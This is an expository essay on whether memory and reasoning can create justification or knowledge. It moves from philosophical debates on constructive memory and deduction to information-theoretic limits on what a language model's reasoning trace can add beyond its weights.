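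Suppose Naomi saw three trees beside a road and, because of boundary extension, remembers five. Miyazono and Tooming think she may well be justified this time, because what she saw suggested that there were more trees. But she could have inferred that there were more while she was looking at the three. Jordi Fernández, who also thinks that memory generates justification, rejects the argument from boundary extension for the same reason. Moreover, the inference supports only the claim that there were more than three trees. Unless something else in the scene pointed to five, Naomi's memory of the exact number is no better than a guess.

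The same problem arises for a proposal by Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann, which Wang and Michaelian describe. A woman talking to a colleague notices his tie and believes it has diagonal stripes in particular shades of blue, brown and gray. Because she is concentrating on the conversation, she could easily be wrong about the shades. Later she remembers only that the tie had some pattern, which is much more likely to be true. Forgetting has left her with a more reliable belief, but seeing the tie had already given her good grounds for believing it was patterned.

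Reliabilists can object to the standard itself. As Wang and Michaelian explain, reliabilists start from the beliefs people actually hold and ask whether a reliable process produced them. On this view, it would not matter that Naomi could have inferred the belief at the roadside, because she did not form it until later. This may be a fair point about how to use the word "justified." But it makes generation easy, since the driver would again count as a case of it, and it does not show that memory gave Naomi anything she could not have worked out. Reliabilists also need to account for grounds a person has but has not used, and Frise argues in *Upping the Ex Ante Problem for Reliabilism* that their main account fails.

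### Whether memory can do what inference cannot

Miyazono and Tooming nevertheless believe that memory can generate justification. To show this, they look for cases in which the person could not have made the inference earlier, starting with imagination. In some experiments, people predict the behavior of physical objects correctly when they imagine the movement, but get the same question wrong when it is put to them in words. Imagining seems to draw on information about the physical world that is not available to verbal reasoning. If so, imagining an outcome can justify a prediction that the person had no justification for before.

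Miyazono and Tooming argue that event completion works in a similar way. Some psychologists hold that people represent objects as moving along connected, unbroken paths, and that conscious reasoning cannot access this principle. The results of Kominsky and colleagues suggest that the principle guides event completion. Miyazono and Tooming give the example of Naomi, who scored a difficult goal as a child. She fell just after the shot and lost sight of the ball until it was in the net, but she now remembers its whole flight. If her memory has filled in the path correctly, using a principle that her reasoning cannot access, she is justified in believing that the ball took that path. No other source could have given her this justification earlier, so both conditions are met.

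One might object that the people in the experiments were wrong about what they had seen. Miyazono and Tooming answer that a false memory can still make a belief reasonable, and that what people saw in the video did imply the contact. But their answer conflates the claim that the contact happened with the claim that viewers saw it. The video gave viewers reason to believe that the man had made contact with the ball, and they could have inferred this without any help from memory. Memory added the false claim that they had seen the contact.

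Another difficulty is that imagination, not just memory, seems to use the principle about unbroken paths. Miyazono and Tooming reply that memory and imagination may be a single process, in which case imagination is not a separate source. If they are two processes, only memory represents events as part of one's own past, so only memory can use the principle to justify beliefs about what one experienced.

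Naomi could still have worked out some of this explicitly. She knows that a ball which left her foot and ended up in the net must have traveled from one to the other, so she can infer that it followed a continuous path, though perhaps not whether it curled or dipped on the way. The argument is strongest for details like the curl or dip, if she really has no other way to reach them, but the evidence is also weakest there. The experiments tested whether people fill in a brief moment, not whether they get the details of a longer flight right. Miyazono and Tooming acknowledge that their example covers a longer gap than the experiments did.

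Even if the example works, the justification comes from things Naomi already had: her glimpses of the ball and a mind that represents objects as moving in unbroken paths. She could put the two together only by remembering.

### What a memory represents about its own origin

Fernández relies on a different kind of new content. He holds that when a person remembers an event, her memory represents both that the event happened and that the memory comes from her own experience of it. Suppose Naomi did watch the ball all the way into the net. Seeing it gave her grounds to believe that she had scored, but it could not have given her grounds to believe anything about where her memory came from, because the memory did not exist yet. If her memory now justifies her in believing that it comes from seeing the goal, it meets both of Miyazono and Tooming's conditions.

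This argument avoids the problem of earlier inference, but it depends on Fernández's account of what memories represent, which Wang and Michaelian call unorthodox. Even if the account is right, the newly justified belief is about where the memory came from. Naomi has no better grounds for believing that the ball went in than she had when she saw it.

### Improving a belief that began without support

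In the examples so far, memory added something to what a person had perceived. A more extreme possibility is that memory could justify an old belief that had no support when the person formed it. Goldman and Senor deny this, and Goldman's verdict on the Sally who read the *National Enquirer* is an example. Frise argues in *Reliabilism's Memory Loss* that reliabilism implies memory can justify such a belief.

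The argument depends on how reliabilists treat two kinds of process. Processes that start from beliefs, such as inference, produce a justified belief if the starting beliefs are justified and the process tends to lead from true beliefs to true beliefs. Other processes, such as basic perception, do not start from beliefs, and they produce justified beliefs if they are reliable. A belief has to satisfy only one of these rules to be justified.

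In Frise's example, Rico forms a belief for no good reason and keeps it in memory. Frise doesn't specify the belief, but suppose it is that Rico's aunt was at a wedding he attended. Years later Rico thinks back to the wedding, and his memory reconstructs a scene with his aunt in it, without drawing on the old belief or any other. His belief that she was there now has two independent causes, the memory of the old belief and the reconstruction. Simply keeping the old belief does not make it justified. But the reconstruction is a reliable process that did not start from beliefs, so according to reliabilism Rico's belief is now justified.

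Frise thinks this is bad for reliabilists, because Goldman recommended reliabilism because it makes a belief's history matter. If a reliable process operating now can justify a belief regardless of its past, history matters less than Goldman claimed. Reliabilists must therefore either accept that memory can justify any belief, however it began, or give up their theory.

Frise compares this conclusion to testimony, which makes it seem less strange. If a credible witness told Rico that his aunt was at the wedding, his belief would become justified even though he first adopted it for no good reason. And if the reconstructed scene draws on what Rico saw at the wedding, perception had given him grounds all along, so by Miyazono and Tooming's standard, memory would again have generated no new justification.

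The memory's support for the belief depends largely on the reconstruction being independent of what Rico already believed. If he pictures his aunt at the wedding because he already believes she was there, the process starts from an unjustified belief, and the memory adds no support. Frise considers the possibility that old beliefs always influence recollection in this way, and replies that reliabilism would then have an unacceptable consequence, because no later experience could make an unjustified belief justified. But even if this influence is only occasional, Rico may be unable to tell when it occurs, because a scene that his old belief produced could be just as vivid as one that arose independently.

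### Memory for events and memory for facts

Wang and Michaelian report that generativism is now the dominant view and that few philosophers have recently defended preservationism. But most of the arguments from new content concern episodic memory, which is memory for events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with semantic memory, which stores facts. If you tell a friend that something strange happened to you, she may later remember that it happened, but she cannot remember the event itself. Miyazono and Tooming limit their argument about event completion to episodic memory. They also report Senor's view that the argument from constructive memory to new justification does not apply to semantic memory.

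Answering a closed-book question is more like using semantic memory. A person can know the year of Pennington's induction without remembering learning it, and a language model that gives the year is not recalling an experience of the event. Event completion, the most promising case for generativism, has no obvious counterpart here. The start and end of a ball's flight limit where it could have gone in between, but what one knows about Pennington's life barely narrows down the year of a posthumous honor. Fernández's argument does not transfer easily either, since it concerns memories that represent themselves as coming from one's own experience.

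As Frise points out, the line between the two kinds of memory is not sharp. Memory for facts may be constructive too. Michaelian cites a theory, based partly on artificial neural networks, that the brain replays individual episodes and gradually extracts what they have in common. Generalizations formed this way would be new content.

Word lists give a simpler example. People who have studied a list containing "nurse" and "hospital" often remember that it also contained "doctor," which it did not. Miyazono and Tooming think this belief can be reasonable, though false, because the word fits the rest of the list. But then the person could have inferred that "doctor" was on the list as soon as she had read the other words. And no year is as obvious a guess for Pennington's induction as "doctor" is for such a list.

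The experiments on remembered events therefore give little reason to think that recalling an isolated fact can justify more than what was stored. The distinction between new content and new justification still applies, because it does not depend on the kind of memory. If a model writes down a year that it had not stored, it has produced new content, but the year may have no support. If the model derives the year from other information it had stored, the answer has support. By Miyazono and Tooming's standard, though, that support may not be new, because the grounds for the answer were there before the model wrote anything.

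## Whether a conclusion adds anything to its premises

Someone who knows that Pennington died in 1952 and that Berners-Lee was born in 1955 seems to have everything she needs to say which event came first, so it is unclear what she gains by working it out. This is an old puzzle about deduction, reasoning in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. That guarantee holds only if the conclusion does not go beyond the premises. But if the premises already contain the conclusion, nobody should learn anything by drawing it, and people do learn a great deal of mathematics by deduction.

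### The puzzle of deduction

John Stuart Mill stated the puzzle in *A System of Logic* (1843), using the example of the Duke of Wellington, who was then alive. All men are mortal and the Duke is a man, so the Duke is mortal. Mill pointed out that someone who doubts whether the Duke will die is not entitled to assert that all men will, because the Duke is one of them. The premise therefore assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

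Mill thought that the real inference comes earlier, when people see John, Thomas and many others die and conclude that all men are mortal, so he did not dismiss reasoning as useless. In his view, the general claim is a note of what that evidence supports. Concluding from it that the Duke of Wellington is mortal only means reading the note, much as a person might look up a fact in her notebook that she first learned some other way.

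In a commentary on the Logic Museum page, Edward Buckner objects that people can be certain of a general claim without being certain of every instance. An examiner who has marked all the papers knows that every candidate passed. If the papers were anonymous, she may not know that Susan was a candidate, or therefore that Susan passed. Buckner is right, but Mill's point about evidence still holds. The examiner's grounds for thinking that Susan passed are the marks she gave, and when she finds out that Susan was a candidate, she learns only that one of those marks was Susan's.

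The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave the puzzle its modern name, the "scandal of deduction." It arises because a common way to measure the information in a statement is to count the possibilities it rules out. The premises of a valid argument already rule out every possibility in which the conclusion is false, so the conclusion rules out nothing more. By this measure, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gave mathematicians no new information, since the theorem follows from axioms they already accepted. One response is to find a better measure of information, and another is to look at what changes for the person who does the reasoning.

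Michael Dummett took the second approach. As Pinto (2001) explains in *The Justification of Deduction*, Dummett thought that deduction has to meet two demands. To be legitimate, it must draw only conclusions that people can recognize using what they already have in recognizing the premises. To be useful, it must allow people to accept the premises before they accept the conclusion. Dummett saw no contradiction here, because accepting the premises only makes it possible to recognize the conclusion, and people do not act on every such possibility. But he found it hard to describe the link between premises and conclusion in a way that shows how deduction meets both demands.

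One of his favorite examples was Euler's proof that nobody could walk through eighteenth-century Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. People could have settled this before Euler by listing and checking every route. Euler found a better way to represent the problem. A walker who enters a district by one bridge has to leave it by another, so each district must have an even number of bridges, except perhaps the ones where the walk starts and ends. Königsberg had four districts, each with an odd number of bridges, so the walk is impossible. Every fact in the proof was on the map, but a person could study the map for a long time without noticing the answer.

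A step in a proof like Euler's can be easy and still make progress. Someone has to take it, and the hard part for Euler was finding which steps to take. One could instead call each step trivial and attribute the surprise to combining many of them, but Pinto thinks Dummett would reject this, because if each step makes no progress, a chain of them makes none either. According to *Dummett, Analytic and Synthetic Deductions* (2024), Dummett's own work contains a helpful distinction. People can recognize some deductions as valid merely by grasping the concepts involved, while others require them to go beyond the concepts, and only the second kind increases knowledge.

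### Believing something and being ready to believe it

People have many beliefs that they are not thinking about. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes beliefs of this kind from mere dispositions to believe. For example, anyone who knows that Pennington died in 1952 will say at once that she never owned a smartphone, but has probably never considered the question before. On Audi's view, such a person did not believe it all along, but was disposed to believe it and formed the belief when the question came up.

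If every answer a person could readily give were already a belief, someone who knows that Pennington died in 1952 would also hold endless beliefs about the things Pennington never owned. Beliefs also guide what people do, while a disposition to believe may not. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) gives the example of someone who knows that today is Wednesday and that she should not use a certain campus parking lot on Wednesdays, yet does not realize that she should avoid the lot today. She may well drive to it anyway, which would be odd if she already believed the conclusion but makes sense if she has not yet put the premises together.

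The distinction between stored beliefs and dispositions may be less secure than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Frise that, on a leading theory of belief, people have no stored beliefs, because human memory does not keep representations in the way the theory requires. For language models, the test for stored facts used by Calderon and colleagues can draw a similar distinction without relying on a theory of belief. By that test, a model may well have stored Pennington's year of death, but it is unlikely to have stored anything about Pennington and smartphones, even if it can answer a question about them quickly.

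Audi's distinction works well for the smartphone question because the answer is so easy to reach. It helps less with Fermat's Last Theorem. Accepting the principles from which the theorem follows did not dispose anyone in 1700 to believe it on reflection, since excellent mathematicians reflected on it for centuries without finding a proof. A reasoner who believed everything that follows from her beliefs would be logically omniscient. Theories that represent a person's beliefs as a set of possibilities treat everyone this way, because whatever follows from the beliefs is true in every possibility in the set. This simplification is useful for some purposes, but it assumes that people have already deduced everything that follows from their beliefs.

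People miss consequences that are only a few steps away. Lombrozo gives two premises: everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and a neighbor called Sarah loves Taylor Swift. It follows that Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris. Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah. Harris therefore loves Sarah, so everyone, including Trump, loves Harris. Each step applies the same rule, but hardly anyone sees the conclusion when they first read the premises.

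Longer deductions can be out of reach even for a reasoner who knows a method for finding them. One way to check whether a conclusion follows from some premises is to list every combination of true and false for the simple statements in them. Three statements have eight combinations, but 30 have more than a billion. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) builds on this difference with a series of systems of logic in which deeper inferences need more computation, so a reasoner with limited resources can reach some consequences of what it accepts and not others. On this approach, a conclusion can be new to a reasoner who already had the premises, because deriving it takes further computation.

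### Learning by thinking

Lombrozo calls learning without any new observation "learning by thinking". Einstein learned about relativity by imagining what it would be like to travel on a photon, and students often learn more from a text when they explain it to themselves. In one sense they gain no information, since they have only what was already in their minds. Lombrozo's explanation is that the mind can hold information in a form that can't be used for the task at hand, and that thinking can change the form.

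It is easier, for example, to multiply XLVII by XIX after rewriting them as 47 and 19. The numbers are the same, but the method taught in schools works only on the digits. Lombrozo says that the two forms have different accessibility conditions, meaning that they allow different mental processes to use the information. Similarly, the driver can use the conclusion that she should avoid the lot *today* to decide where to turn and to work out that she needs ten more minutes to walk back to her car, which she couldn't do with either premise alone.

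The account also covers thinking that has no obvious premises. Suppose three gears interlock in a row and the one on the left turns clockwise. Most people find the direction of the gear on the right by picturing the movement. They may never have put into words how one gear turns the next, but picturing the movement uses that information and gives them an answer they can state. Explaining can work the same way. Some research suggests that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes. A person may be unable to state this preference, but it acts like a premise, and she gains a conclusion that depends on it.

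A hidden premise can be false, though. Lombrozo describes a child who always checks inside her shoe before putting it on because her family does. When someone asks why, she says she is looking for spiders. If that is why the people around her check their shoes, she may have learned something by making sense of her own habit. But she could just as easily have invented a wrong reason that seemed equally sensible to her. Lombrozo acknowledges that such conclusions aren't guaranteed to be true, and argues only that evolution, experience or design may have made the processes behind them somewhat reliable. That is a reason to trust a process with a good record, but the child's guess about spiders has no such record behind it.

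Language models can learn by thinking in this sense. Lombrozo reports that GPT-4 first denied that 420 is 60% of 700, then multiplied 700 by 0.60, got 420 and corrected itself. According to work Lombrozo describes, writing out steps helps because training texts tend to mention closely related things together, so a model guesses better about closely related things than about distant ones. A chain of short inferences can then connect two things that the texts never mentioned together. The comparison of Pennington with Berners-Lee fits this description.

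An ideal learner might work out every consequence of a fact as soon as she learned it. Real learners can't, because the consequences are endless and their memory and time are limited. They also don't know which consequences they will need, and if the fact turns out to be wrong, they will have spread the mistake. Lombrozo concludes that people and machines do better to draw conclusions "on demand." Lombrozo also suggests that a system with very reliable storage and retrieval might recall an answer, while one with noisier retrieval would use reasoning or simulation.

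Lombrozo's standard explains how someone can learn without observing anything, but it does not separate recall from derivation. A person who remembers a name after going through the alphabet has also made available something that was in her mind in an unusable form. By the same standard, a model that gives the right year for Pennington's induction after a reasoning trace has gained as much as one that works out the comparison with Berners-Lee, although only the comparison required an inference.

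### When a valid argument gives no new support

A valid argument usually both makes its conclusion available and supports it, but these are different things. *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the example of Jones, who has eaten a large risotto made with poisonous toadstools. The meal is evidence that he has absorbed a lethal dose, which means that he will soon die. Anyone who learns what Jones ate therefore gains a reason to believe that he will die. Philosophers say that the justification transmits from the premise to the conclusion.

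A premise passes its justification to a conclusion only if the person has justification for the premise, knows that the conclusion follows from it, and has justification for the conclusion because of those two things. The second condition bears on a question left over from the debate about memory. Miyazono and Tooming count a source as generating justification only if the person had no grounds for the claim before. If having the premises were enough to have such grounds, deduction could never meet this standard. But people who knew the map of Königsberg did not know that it implied the walk was impossible, so they lacked part of what Euler's proof later gave them. Replying that a perfectly rational person would have seen the connection brings back logical omniscience. In the smartphone question, the connection is so obvious that the grounds were already there in any useful sense. Deduction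 can therefore provide support that the reasoner did not have, most clearly when the connection is hard to find.

Sometimes, however, a person has good grounds for a premise and knows that the conclusion follows, but gains no support for the conclusion by inferring it. In *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, Wright (2003) discusses Fred Dretske's example of a zoo visitor who sees striped animals in a pen and believes that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules disguised as zebras. This inference is valid, and the animals' appearance is normally good evidence that they are zebras. But the visitor has not checked for disguises, and disguised mules would look the same to her. She assumed that the animals were not disguised when she formed her belief that they are zebras, so she cannot discover that they are not disguised by reasoning from that belief.

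Dretske took the zebra example to show that closure fails, because a person can be justified in believing a claim without being justified in believing what she knows to follow from it. Wright (2022), in *Closure and Transmission Again*, states one closure principle roughly as follows: if someone can know a claim, and can know that it entails another, she can also know the other. Wright argues that closure holds in the zebra example and only transmission fails. If the visitor had no right to assume that the animals were undisguised, she would have no right to rely on their appearance either. So if she is justified in believing that they are zebras, she is also justified in believing that they are not disguised mules. But the second justification cannot come from the first, because she needed the second beforehand.

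Wright's diagnosis is convincing, because it would be strange to say, "Those are zebras, but for all I can tell they are painted mules." It also explains why the same inference can work with other evidence. Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins. Someone who cannot tell them apart sees a girl who looks like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and infers that she is not Jocelyn. This gives him no reason to rule out Jocelyn, since Jocelyn would look the same. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if he has seen a passport identifying the girl as Jessica, the inference gives him a reason. The premise and conclusion are the same in both cases, so the difference is whether the grounds for the premise depend on the conclusion.

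Not everyone accepts that the zebra argument gives its conclusion no support. Tucker (2010), in *When Transmission Fails*, describes that verdict only as popular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard notes that most visitors know that disguising mules would be expensive and easy to expose, so they can know that the animals are not disguised. This is true, but then the support comes from what they know about zoos, not from the inference. Others distinguish justifying a conclusion from resolving doubt about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* reports this as a defense of G. E. Moore's argument, which infers that the external world exists from the fact that he has hands. An argument might justify its conclusion for someone who never questioned it without helping someone who does. Even if that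 is right, a visitor who suspects a disguise needs to look more closely at the animals.

The same problem can arise in a reasoning trace. Suppose a model is unsure whether Pennington's induction was in 2018 or 2019, and writes that it was in 2018 and therefore not in 2019. The inference is valid, but it cannot settle whether the model has confused the two years, because the model could write the same thing if it had. The comparison with Berners-Lee normally avoids this problem, because the grounds for the year of her death and the year of his birth don't depend on which came first. They can therefore support the conclusion that Pennington died before he was born. They could not if the model had assumed that she died before his birth and then chosen 1952 to fit.

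### Conclusions that go beyond the premises

Inductive reasoning makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. So does explanatory reasoning, which infers a claim because it would explain the evidence. The conclusions of these inferences rule out possibilities that the premises leave open, so the puzzle of deduction does not arise for them. The conclusions can also be false when all the premises are true. Mill held that all real inference is of this kind, so he thought the evidence for the Duke's mortality was the deaths of other people.

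Such inferences depend on background information as well as evidence. Wright describes hearing a loud rumble in his office and feeling the building shake. If the sky is dark and the air is heavy, this is evidence of a storm, but if the sky is clear and the office overlooks a street full of trucks, it probably isn't. A large brown bird of prey on a fence post may be a golden eagle in the Scottish Highlands, but in Welsh farmland it is more likely to be a buzzard.

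This dependence can also cause transmission failure. In another of Wright's examples, a traveler hears an airport agent announce the final boarding call for a flight. He infers that the agent has just warned passengers in English, which implies that the agent understands some English. But the sounds were evidence of a warning only because he already assumed that the agent understood English, so he gains no new reason to believe it.

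Suppose a model has not stored the year Pennington was inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but has stored that the Hall began in 1973. It can deduce that she was inducted in 1973 or later, and this conclusion is as secure as the premise. To reach the actual year, 2018, it would have to guess by inductive reasoning from other facts, such as when the Hall began to honor inventors it had overlooked. That guess would be much more specific than the deduction, but most of what it added would have little support unless the model had stored something that pointed to one particular year.

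### What memory carries through a long argument

*Content Preservation* (Burge 1993) begins with Descartes's observation that people remember having gone through the links of a long deduction but do not see them all at once. Descartes admitted that this leaves more room for error. Burge holds that people can still know the conclusion by proof, with a justification that does not depend on the senses.

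Burge argues that memory brings back each earlier step together with the support it had. If a mathematician had to add the premise that her memory is usually accurate, every long proof would rest partly on evidence about her memory. Burge thinks she doesn't need this premise, any more than someone following a short argument needs a premise about his powers of attention. *Is Memory Preservation?* accepts that people may use what they seem to remember without such a premise, but questions Burge's assumption that memory simply preserves content. David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith make the related objection that memory reconstructs what it delivers, so relying on it brings in a justification that depends on experience. *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation* (Lawlor 2002) describes their objection and defends Burge against it.

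A proof with a mistake in it tests Burge's view. Suppose Maya works on a theorem for three days. On Monday she proves a lemma, a smaller result she will need later, but she divides both sides of an equation by a quantity that might be zero, which is not allowed. By Wednesday she remembers the lemma but not how she proved it. She makes no more mistakes and reaches the theorem. As far as she can tell, her proof is sound.

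If memory only carries forward the support that a step already had, then Maya, who had no proof of the lemma on Monday, has no proof of the theorem on Wednesday, however careful she was in between. The theorem may be false. If it happens to be true, she has reached it by luck, like the man who mistook a dog for a sheep. This seems the right judgment of the proof but a harsh one of Maya, who is a good mathematician and rarely makes mistakes. It may be quite reasonable for her to trust a lemma that she remembers proving.

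But it is reasonable because of her record, which is the kind of evidence that Burge said she did not need. Support from a record also gets weaker as a proof gets longer. Suppose Maya gets 999 steps out of 1,000 right and her mistakes are independent. The probability that a 500-step proof contains no mistakes is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. The theorem is more likely to be true than this because some mistakes do no harm, but she should still be much less sure of it than of any single step.

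The two accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. Burge describes the support a theorem has if every step was sound, while Maya's record shows how confident she should be that every step was. She cannot remember Monday's reasoning, so she would have to go back over it to find the mistake, and she might still miss it. In an experiment Lombrozo reports, people judged arguments about reasoning problems without knowing that some were their own from earlier in the study. They rejected about two-thirds of their own invalid arguments, fewer than a computer that checks every step would reject.

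A language model that writes out its reasoning is in some ways better placed than Maya, because its earlier steps stay in the trace and it can go back to them, as GPT-4 did with its percentage. Mistakes stay there too, and the model may build on them. The trace also preserves only what the model wrote. If a trace begins by stating that Pennington died in 1952, the year comes from the weights with no record of how it got there, much as the lemma came to Maya on Wednesday.

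## What information theory allows computation to add

Everything a model writes in answer to a closed-book question comes from its weights, the question and the random numbers it uses to choose among likely words. None of these has contact with the world while the model is reasoning, so it seems that a reasoning trace cannot contain more information about a fact than the model had before writing it. This is the strongest formal argument that reasoning cannot create factual knowledge. It rests on a theorem of information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

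### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so a fact with eight equally likely values has three bits. The mutual information between two things is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

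Let F be a contingent fact (one that could have been otherwise), W the model's weights, R its reasoning trace and A its answer. The weights carry information about the world because they depend on the training texts, which depend on what happened. If the Hall had inducted Pennington in a different year, people would have written different things about her, and training on those texts would have produced slightly different weights.

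F can affect the answer only by way of the weights. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, calls such a sequence a Markov chain and proves that information about its starting point cannot increase along it. This result is the data processing inequality. Applied to a model that answers after writing a trace, it gives:

I(F;A | question) ≤ I(F;W | question)

The words after the bar mean that both sides leave out whatever the question reveals about F, since a leading question can give away part of the answer. The proof has two steps. First, someone who knows both the weights and the answer knows no more about F than someone who knows only the weights, because the model produced the answer from the weights without any further contact with F. Second, someone who knows only the answer cannot know more about F than someone who knows both. The result holds for a trace of any length,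 as long as the random numbers have nothing to do with F.

The inequality is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to. It limits the information in an answer to what the weights contain, and a model that answers immediately may use much less than that. If the weights store 2018 and the model answers 2019, information has been lost between the weights and the answer, and a reasoning trace could recover it. The inequality also allows derivation, because I(F;W) includes everything in the weights that bears on F, whether or not any text stated F. Weights that store Pennington's death in 1952 and Berners-Lee's birth in 1955 already determine whether Pennington died before Berners-Lee was born. The inequality excludes only information about F that the weights do not contain in any form. This resembles the preservationist view that all the support for a remembered belief came from a source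 other than memory.

### A fact the weights leave open

Suppose an archivist put a letter in one of eight boxes, chosen at random. The only information about its location in the model's training texts is that it is on the top shelf, which holds four of the boxes. The uncertainty about the box was three bits before training and is two bits given the weights, so the weights carry one bit of information about it. The model can do no better than guess among four equally likely boxes, so it will be right at most 25% of the time.

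Xu and Yu (2026) prove more generally, in *Probe Before You Preach*, that anyone guessing from fixed evidence has an error rate of at least 1 minus the probability of the most likely candidate. Here, the minimum is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Fano's inequality gives the same result in bits. If someone chooses among s candidates and is wrong with probability p, the remaining uncertainty is at most H₂(p) + p log₂(s − 1), where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With four candidates, this expression reaches the required two bits only when p is 75%.

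A longer trace does not help. The model could discuss how archivists usually shelve letters, but this archivist chose at random. Taking the most common answer from a hundred traces would not help either. If the model names a different top-shelf box in each of four attempts, one of them must be right, so it would get full marks on a test that requires only one correct answer in four attempts. But the model could not tell which attempt was right. The limit applies to averages, so a single trace can also name the right box by luck.

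Xu and Yu apply the argument to a model that acts as a mathematics tutor. A student writes that (−2)² is −4. She may have squared 2 and then put the minus sign in front, multiplied −2 by 2, or known the rule and slipped. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she slipped and the two misunderstandings are equally likely. Each misunderstanding has a probability of 40%, so a tutor who sees only her answer can identify the cause at most 40% of the time. Xu and Yu show that a reasoning trace adds zero bits about the cause if the model generates it from the problem and the student's answer alone. They note that this does not show that longer reasoning makes a model overconfident, which is a question for experiments.

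### A fact the weights settle but do not state

Suppose the owner of a safe chose the smaller prime factor of 8051 as its code, and the model's training texts mentioned this but never gave the code. The code is a contingent fact, because the owner could have chosen another. But the weights leave no uncertainty about it, since 8051 has only one smaller prime factor. The data processing inequality therefore allows the model to be right every time.

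Knowing this is not enough to open the safe. In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the mathematician Carl Pomerance describes being given five minutes to factor the same number in a high school contest around 1960. One method is to try dividing 8051 by each prime up to its square root, which is about 90. Pomerance was confident he could do this in time, but he suspected a trick and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. That left too little time for the division, and he missed the problem. The trick is that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². This equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97, so the code is 83.

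In Shannon's sense, Pomerance had all the information about the answer from the moment the contest began. He still had to work the answer out, and the inequality doesn't account for this because mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to use information. A model that writes out the trick correctly answers a factual question it might otherwise have got wrong, while staying within the limit set by the inequality.

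### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that does take account of this work. They start with the set of prediction rules that a reasoner is able to use, which they call V. Each rule takes some evidence X and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. A rule's surprise is 0 bits if it was certain of the true value, 1 bit if it gave that value a probability of one half, and 3 bits if it gave it one eighth. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve with the evidence, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

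I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is the same as Shannon's mutual information.

A reasoner might have memorized the factors of 8051, so this example uses many safes instead of one. Each safe's code is one of the sixteen primes from 23 to 89, all equally likely, and its label shows the code multiplied by some larger prime. Without the label, the code has four bits of uncertainty. The label always determines the code, so the mutual information between them is four bits.

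A reasoner with no time to divide must treat all sixteen codes as equally likely, so she gets no usable information from the label. One with time to test eight of the primes finds the code in half of cases, and her surprise is then zero. Otherwise eight candidates remain, and her surprise is three bits. Her average surprise is 1.5 bits instead of four, so she gets 2.5 bits of usable information. With time to test all sixteen, she would get the full four.

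If somebody writes "83 × 97" next to 8051, and does the same for the other safes, the reasoner who cannot divide can read off the codes. The usable information rises from zero to four bits, although the mutual information has not changed. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which makes it easier to predict things from it even though the encrypted text already determined its content. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information under the data processing inequality. A trace can do this for a language model. If V is the set of rules the model can apply without writing anything down, the steps in its trace are like the factors on the label.

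This does not get around the 25% limit in the archive. No rule can have a lower average surprise than the uncertainty the weights leave. So if a reasoner can at least represent how likely each box was at the start, computation can bring it up to Shannon's limit but not past it. The definition is also generous, because it assumes the reasoner uses the best available rule, which would ignore worthless notes. A real model may rely on a wrong factorization it has written down and do worse than if it had written nothing.

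Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop a related idea for the data that models learn from. They consider only programs that run within a time limit, and choose the one with the smallest total of program length and the surprise that remains when it predicts the data. The length of this program is the data's "epiplexity," the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The remaining surprise is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to that observer.

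The researchers tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change at each step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps under each of three rules. The starting row always determines the result, so in Shannon's sense the result adds no information. Under the first rule, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, and there was little structure to learn. Under the second, they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the result from randomness. Under the third, they kept improving slowly and learned a great deal of structure.

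So computation can produce something new for a limited observer, but how much of it is useful depends on the computation, not just on how long it runs. Epiplexity measures what a model learns in training, not what a reasoning trace contributes to a particular answer. But a long trace may also contain nothing that the model can use.

### What a trace lets a transformer compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but a step that needs the result of an earlier step must happen in a later layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that when a transformer writes no intermediate tokens, the number of steps it can do in sequence depends on its number of layers. If it writes T intermediate tokens,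 it can do about T steps in sequence.

Without a reasoning trace, idealized transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of simple logical gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit of a trace depends on how its length grows with the input. A trace that grows logarithmically, gaining a few tokens each time the input doubles, adds little. One that grows in proportion to the input lets the model keep track of a changing situation, such as the position of a piece after a list of moves. If the trace can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the input length.

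Most researchers believe that P is much larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out. These results also describe what some transformer could do with ideal weights, and a trained model may not have learned to do it.

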